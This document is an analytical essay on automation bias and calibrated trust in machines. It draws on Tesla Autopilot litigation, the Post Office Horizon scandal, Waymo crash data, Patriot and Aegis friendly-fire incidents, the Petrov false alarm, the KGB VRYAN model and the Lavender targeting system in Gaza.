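In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switches on automatic steering, and suspended that feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without any training and that drivers could easily ignore its written instructions. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation, which covered the update.

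The most important court case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee had bent down to look for a phone he had dropped when his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

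Tesla complained that references to chief executive Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. The judge was unconvinced and upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Electrek, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court. The victims' side argues that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

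The verdict leaves open how much the name and the marketing mattered, since people reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* covers a separate suit by buyers over Tesla's "self-driving" claims, in which the company argues that there is no proof that all of them saw the web page in question. That is a reasonable objection to blaming the advertising for what every owner believes. It does little to defend the design, because a company that knows its customers will grow complacent has to plan for it, whatever the cause.

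### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu developed for the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. The people who believed its records were deferring to an ordinary computer, not to AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, the person who ran the branch. It often demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfall, and it could prosecute them itself without going through the police.

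Law Gazette reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon's evidence between 1999 and 2015, or over fifty a year. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* gives the average before Horizon as six a year. Such a jump should have raised doubts about the software. The computer might instead have been catching thieves who had previously escaped, but the Post Office could have tested that explanation by looking for the missing money.

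Because theft is rare, even a fairly reliable accounting system can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ten people in 10,000 branches steal in a given year, and that the software correctly records all ten shortfalls but also wrongly reports one in 0.5% of the honest branches. That gives about 60 suspects, of whom 50 are innocent, even though the system is correct for 99.5% of branches. A court that knew only that the computer usually worked could not tell how weak the evidence was.

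A change in English law made it harder to find out whether a computer was at fault. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 Act that took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

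A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault in Horizon to do so, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the system's error records. Solicitors Journal sets out the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission had wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. If that were true, an honest sub-postmaster could have pointed to the error. But Horizon's faults could create a shortfall with no visible cause, and the defendant could then say only that the money had never been there.

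The presumption's exact role in the convictions is less certain than campaigners sometimes imply. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says nobody seems to have formally invoked it in the Horizon cases, but that it affected them anyway. That is plausible, since lawyers have little reason to argue about something they know a court will presume.

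Belief in the computer was not the only cause of the Post Office scandal. Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of automation bias, but they also quote a researcher who blames a "gross failure of management". The Post Office had its reputation and money at stake. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. By then, some of its managers may have been defending the institution whatever they thought of the software. Deference to the machine better explains why courts and juries convicted sub-postmasters, since they had nothing to gain from a conviction.

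In 2019 a group of 555 sub-postmasters won their case in the High Court after showing that Horizon was unreliable and could create shortfalls. Parliament later overturned hundreds of convictions. By October 2025 more than 9,000 claimants had received over £1.2 billion in compensation, according to the BBC's *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice*.

The presumption has been slower to go. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it in January 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's worry that cases might take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The old rule had a similar drawback, since a sound prosecution could fail on a technicality. As a middle course, one amendment put to Parliament would have let courts ask whoever submits computer evidence how reliable it is. Such questioning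 seems enough to distinguish a breathalyser with a calibration certificate from an accounting system with a secret list of bugs.

As of late 2026, Parliament does not appear to have changed the rule. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* describes another amendment in the House of Lords and reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

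### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It found 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. Waymo also gives the reduction for two narrower kinds of crash. The other columns in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

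| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The estimate in the last row is much less certain than the one in the first because it is based on so few crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 85% and 99%.

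IIHS has provided an outside check on Waymo's analysis of its own cars, covering about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Deciding which crashes to count took some judgment, and the results varied by city, with a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

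The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars may have a smaller advantage over a careful, sober driver than over the average one, but a passenger who hails a human driver cannot be sure of getting someone careful and sober.

The public remains wary of driverless cars. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 43% of Americans would be not at all comfortable riding in one and another 28% not too comfortable. Only 5% said they had ever ridden in one. Some of the uncomfortable may accept that the cars are safe but dislike riding without a driver. Gallup came closer to measuring beliefs about performance when it found that Americans think AI drives worse than people. If they have Waymo in mind, they are badly wrong. But Gallup asked about AI in general, and somebody thinking of an unsupervised Tesla on Autopilot would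 have had some reason for that answer.

Underrating Waymo's safety does a single passenger very little harm. On a ten-mile trip, choosing Waymo over an average human driver lowers the chance of an injury crash by about 3 in 100,000, so a nervous person can reasonably decline. The harm is much larger when a city keeps the cars out. At the rates in the table, there are about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo.

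The same cars have also failed in ways that few people would. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Baron (*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*) that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". On 5 November 2026 three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

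California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market that had them. The company says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, and the new incidents happened despite its corrections.

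The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Construction zones make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles, so a car could be dangerous in them and still have an excellent average. Crash counts also leave out near misses, and the regulator should not wait for a road worker to die before acting. Most Americans underrate these cars, but a person who expected 82% fewer injuries among freeway construction crews would be overrating them.

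Incidents like these probably affect opinion more than the statistics do. Video of the taxi and the patrol cars spread widely, but there is no video of crashes that did not happen. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, such as running red lights and driving into crime scenes. The analysis shows where the cars need work, but without a count of how often human drivers do the same things, it cannot show whether the cars drive better than people.

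### Who could check the machine

Outsiders could check Waymo's performance much more easily than Horizon's or Autopilot's. Because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, IIHS could calculate a crash rate itself and find the weaker result in San Francisco. When a fault didn't show up in the average, California could order the cars off the freeways until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. By contrast, sub-postmasters went bankrupt or to prison before a court examined Horizon, the software used to accuse them.

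Autopilot lies somewhere in between. Regulators could investigate crashes and inspect the alerts. But a crash rate for cars with Autopilot switched on measures the software together with a driver who is supposed to supervise it, so owners could not learn from even an accurate figure what would happen if they looked away. They would also need to know how often drivers had to step in and how often drivers failed to notice in time.

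Most of Waymo's competitors have not published the data needed for a comparison either. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither had published its mileage. People who distrust driverless cars in general may therefore be right about some of them. Companies with good safety records also have the most reason to publish, so Waymo may have been open partly because its cars performed well.

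Publishing a good safety record also doesn't guarantee that the public will believe it. Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. The surveys do not test that claim, because they had no question about whether respondents had already seen any crash figures.

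## Trust and distrust in air defence and missile warning

Researchers could spend years comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether the object on its screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Nearly everything the crew knows about it comes from the same equipment the crew would need to check.

Radar follows each object, or "track", and measures its position, speed and height. A separate device called IFF (identification friend or foe) sends out a coded signal, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break down.

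### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on it in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

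During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew checked the target using identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the missile they launched killed both men in the Tornado.

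The RAF's board of inquiry found several reasons for the false symbol. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

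Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew's IFF check may have seemed to confirm the icon independently, but the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track. The crew could not easily get a second opinion, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

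The crew had less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but about a minute according to the ministry. The ministry's figure seems more reliable, since the RAF board had witness statements and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

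The ministry does not give Patriot's operating mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. That can only be the Tornado, because Patriot launched automatically at the other aircraft it shot down. If they are right, a human was in the loop and approved a wrong recommendation.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, so commanders would have a chance to check the target again.

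On 2 April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. Hawley's 2007 report said that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself, but in his later account, the aircraft happened to be near the false track.

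The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He was wrong about what Patriot would do next, and he could have made that mistake even while doubting that the track was real. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

Commanders trusted Patriot a little less after it shot down the Tornado, so they wanted the second look. They still overrated the arrangement as a whole, because an order that sounded like a precaution was enough to launch a missile.

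### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 he asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how it had developed.

Part of the explanation was Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, when it seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles. Some scientists disputed that success, but Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself". The Army then gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews.

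Engineers had also adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and a track is much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. The advice changed once Patriot had to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step.

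Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that operators' training left this out and that the Army let them go on believing the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. He quotes the Army's own inquiries, which described a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that consisted of "rote drills". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

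The crews therefore overrated Patriot, but mostly because the Army had taught them to. Hawley has some stake in this conclusion, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the training.

The Defense Science Board also pointed to causes other than trust. It said the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone" because air-defence systems shared so little information. It also thought a largely automatic system was poorly suited to this war, although heavy missile attacks would have required one.

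The board's figures show why the match was poor. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But US batteries made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were mistakes. A crew member could correctly believe that Patriot almost never endangers a friendly aircraft and still be far too confident in the next missile warning. The figures count only launches, so they do not show how many other false tracks Patriot displayed.

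Trusting Patriot also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so the harm the restriction would have done is unknown.

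The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The Army later taught operators to question Patriot's classifications, but in a 2006 test of new software, crews still made similar mistakes far too often.

### The Army and the Navy compared

The Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles on its warships. Both can work at several levels of automation, up to firing without a human command. But Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy taught opposite habits. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that IFF equipment may be faulty.

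The comparison is useful, but it does not isolate the effect of training. Patriot's main targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, so the Army had a better reason than habit to prefer automatic mode. The Navy manual also tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct IFF reply. A Navy crew that followed this rule might also have shot down the Tornado.

Kahn and colleagues use the Navy's worst Aegis disaster, in 1988, to show that crews who learn to be sceptical of a machine can also make terrible mistakes. But the manual is dated three years after the disaster, so it cannot show how that crew had trained.

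### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner, Flight 655, was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. Vincennes fired two missiles about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

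The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with Aegis's data tapes.

| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, at about 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Only a code type that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

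The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner on his IFF device as it left Bandar Abbas. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that another sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because of the dark room, the flight's delay and a change of time zone.

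Another sailor then began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The Department of Defense quotes him as later saying that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on that officer.

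The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but its radar could not show an aircraft's size. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Before the crew called the airliner an F-14, a sailor had labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" in the system, under regional orders that covered every aircraft coming from Iran.

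The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. Crowe doubted that the correct height would have changed the decision, because so much else looked threatening. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Some of the crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, so it was possible to read the evidence correctly at the time.

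Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis would get the blame, so they had reason to welcome a finding that it had worked. But testimony from Sides supports the tapes on the height and the IFF code, so the central finding seems sound. It does not mean the equipment was well designed for the situation. The large screens did not show height directly, and the investigators recommended changing that and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft.

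The crew of Vincennes misread some of the data from Aegis and overlooked the rest. This is not really algorithm aversion, because they did not reject the machine's advice as inferior. The regional commander may even have trusted Aegis too much. He had no data link to check the report of an F-14, and the investigators list his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for approving the attack. He was relying partly on the system's reputation, but Aegis had never identified the aircraft as an F-14.

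### Petrov and the Soviet missile alert

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile launches.

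Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, had not confirmed the launches. Unlike the Tornado's missing IFF reply, the radar readings were evidence that the satellite computer had not already used.

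The low base rate of real attacks was also a reason to doubt the warning, whatever Petrov thought of computers in general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and that a real attack comes once in a hundred years. Only one alarm in 101 would be genuine, so the system would detect every attack and still be wrong nearly every time it reported one.

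By his own account, he thought the odds were about even. He had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is unproven. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later, but the basic decision is still a good example of justified distrust.

### USS Gettysburg

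On the night of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. A second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), a summary of the investigation and its press coverage.

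This time the equipment was faulty. Some IFF information was out of date or missing from the displays, and the data link that showed where friendly aircraft were kept dropping out. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. According to one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

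The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Defense-Aerospace adds that crews relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed. If so, the crews overrated the displays, but the article is a second-hand summary and does not quote anyone on what they believed about them. The captain may have trusted Aegis too much, or may have lost track of the situation after hours of drone and missile attacks.

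Elsewhere in the carrier's group, a legal officer noticed the markings of a friendly aircraft on a contact that others were treating as a missile. The investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not intervene forcefully enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and the ships had trained together less than planned.

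The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The equipment faults still mattered, because a crew cannot adjust its trust to a system's reliability without knowing what is broken. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and one official said the IFF problem existed "across the board".

### Would less trust have helped?

In every incident except the Soviet alert, people relied too heavily on something, but it was not always a machine.

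| Incident | What people relied on | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's false missile warning | Overrating, encouraged by training |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A standby procedure that one order could undo | Overrating of the safeguard, and confusion about the mode |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Colleagues' mistaken reports | Mainly neither, with some overrating by the regional commander |
| Soviet alert, 1983 | Petrov's own judgment, against the computer | Justified distrust |
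| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty and incomplete information | Possibly overrating, along with equipment faults and poor teamwork |

None of the five cases clearly shows algorithm aversion. The Vincennes comes closest, because its crew should have paid more attention to Aegis. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot might have become an example if Iraq had fired more missiles.

The incidents are also a biased sample. Four became famous because a crew shot at the wrong aircraft, and the fifth because a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. They are therefore good evidence of how people respond to false warnings, but not of how often crews saved lives by trusting correct ones. The nine missile interceptions in Iraq attracted much less attention than the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

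## Target lists and intelligence reports produced with AI

Armed forces also use computers for slower work than air defence, such as compiling lists of people and buildings to attack or writing intelligence reports. An air-defence crew judges one object at a time and usually learns soon afterwards whether it was right. Analysts may have more time for each decision, but they can have thousands of items to check, and a mistake can stay in a database for years before anybody acts on it.

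### The KGB's model of the balance of power

In the 1970s, the KGB tried to automate part of this work with VRYAN, a computer model built to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) describes its database of 40,000 weighted elements. The KGB reportedly based them on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees fed in new data.

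The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and measured Soviet power against it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The KGB reportedly sent the results once a month to the Politburo, the small group that ran the country.

KGB analysts assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and measuring relative strength could not test that assumption. The score may have been roughly right, since American simulations suggested that Soviet nuclear forces were very vulnerable to a surprise attack. A Soviet leader who treated the score as a forecast of American intentions was overrating the model, but one who treated it only as a measure of Soviet weakness was not necessarily doing so.

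The board admitted that it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence of war plans based on the model. It suspected that the numbers impressed the top leaders because they looked scientific and almost all of the leaders had trained as engineers. That would be an example of the machine heuristic, but the board was guessing, since it had interviewed American and British officials and no Soviet ones.

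The historian Simon Miles, who used East European archives, argues that the project was still at an early stage in late 1983, when it supposedly helped bring the world close to nuclear war. That October, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made. Many officials also distrusted computer analysis. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet systems deserved the same suspicion. The East German spymaster Markus Wolf considered the project a waste of time.

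Miles and the board may partly be describing different things. Much of Miles's evidence concerns a list of warning signs, such as unusually full car parks in Washington. Officials were still arguing about that list in 1983. The board describes a model of overall national strength that was already producing reports. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that historians still disagree about the project's importance, and that many KGB documents remain secret. So there is good evidence that the KGB built the model, but little evidence that Soviet leaders trusted it more than their own judgment.

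### From data to a target

Modern decision-support systems take in far more data and produce much more specific advice than earlier ones. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes systems that combine intelligence from many sources, propose targets and rank them. Some now also use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to reason about this material. The table shows a simplified version of the process.

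| Step | Example | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Satellite photographs, intercepted calls | The evidence is old or ambiguous | An analyst who knows the place or the language |
| Record it | A database lists a building as a naval facility | The building changes and the record does not | Whoever maintains the database |
| Draw a conclusion | Software scores a person or identifies a cargo | The conclusion is wrong | An analyst who goes back to the evidence |
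| Present it | A ranked list or a written report | Doubts and sources disappear | A reader who asks where the finding came from |
| Approve action | A commander authorises a strike | Nobody has the time or a reason to object | The commander and the commander's advisers |

A mistake usually becomes harder to see at each step between the raw intelligence and the target list. Somebody who listens to a phone call can wonder whether a word is slang, but a commander may see only a name with a percentage beside it. Checking the name against the database it came from shows only whether somebody copied it correctly. To catch a false entry, a person needs evidence the system has not used, like the ground radar that gave Petrov a reason to doubt the Soviet satellite warning.

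Legal and policy advice may not catch an error in how a target is described. Summers explains that in British targeting a legal adviser asks whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. Both rely on somebody else's description of the target. If a school is described as a naval base, both can reason soundly and still reach the wrong answer.

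Keeping a human in the loop therefore guarantees only that somebody will approve the action. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published a long account of Lavender, an AI-based system. The account relied on anonymous intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) reported the day after it was published that the Israeli military had been using Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza.

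Those officers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had listed, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazine described the officers as a "rubber stamp" (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*) and reported that Lavender made errors in as many as 10% of cases. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

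That remark is unusually direct evidence of belief in machine superiority. The officer may have been right about grieving soldiers, who could easily see militants everywhere. But Lavender was also used for work that experienced analysts had done with time to check their sources, and the officer's comparison does not show that it was better than those analysts.

The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post, in a December 2024 investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that it gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The two descriptions are compatible only if the military meant that an officer, not the software, made the final identification.

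Lavender could give a person a higher score for signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones or addresses, or being named in Hamas files. Some of these signs probably became less useful during the war. Bombing and evacuation orders forced most of Gaza's people from their homes, so ordinary families were changing addresses too. Unless the developers adjusted for this, Lavender would have been less accurate during the war than in any prewar test.

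The Post and +972 give different pictures of how carefully people checked the results.

| | +972 | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Anonymous intelligence officers | More than a dozen people, many of them anonymous, and documents |
| Time per review | Often about 20 seconds | From three minutes to five hours |
| Confirmation needed | Mainly that the target was male | One piece of human intelligence instead of the earlier two, and at times only that the target was male |
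| Accuracy | Errors in up to 10% of cases | No overall figure, but an audit found one language program less accurate than a human officer |

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post when they argue that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The Post's article does not really settle this, because its range of three minutes to five hours also covers recommendations from Gospel, a system that finds tunnels, rocket launchers and other military sites. The same article quotes a soldier who said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Checking only that somebody is male would also take less than three minutes. The article shows that some reviews took hours, but the short reviews that +972 described may have happened in other units or other weeks.

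Human sources matter more than the minutes spent reviewing each target, because militants are a small share of Gaza's population. Even a fairly accurate system would therefore list many civilians, and independent evidence is needed to remove them. The military also used facial recognition to match live photographs of people at home with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A match could show that soldiers had found the person on the list, but not that the person belonged on it. According to the Post, some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active militants.

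Some of the Post's sources trace these problems to excessive faith in AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, had written a book predicting that within five years technology could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and gave engineers a larger role. Former commanders met to share their concern about a "religious attitude toward AI".

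Internal audits suggest that some of this faith was misplaced. One found that AI systems for Arabic misunderstood slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish between the two meanings. If the unit gave a program a job that a human officer would have done more accurately, it overrated the program.

These critics may have had their own reasons to blame the technology, since the reforms reduced the influence of people like them. Sariel declined to comment. Two former commanders also told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, because the unit had made it harder for analysts to take warnings to the top. Their account describes a bad organisational decision as much as a mistake about what software could do.

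Analysts could click on a prediction to see the data behind it, but the reports they sent to senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. Commanders were therefore trusting the intelligence service as a whole, and could not have been deferring to Lavender if they did not know it was the source.

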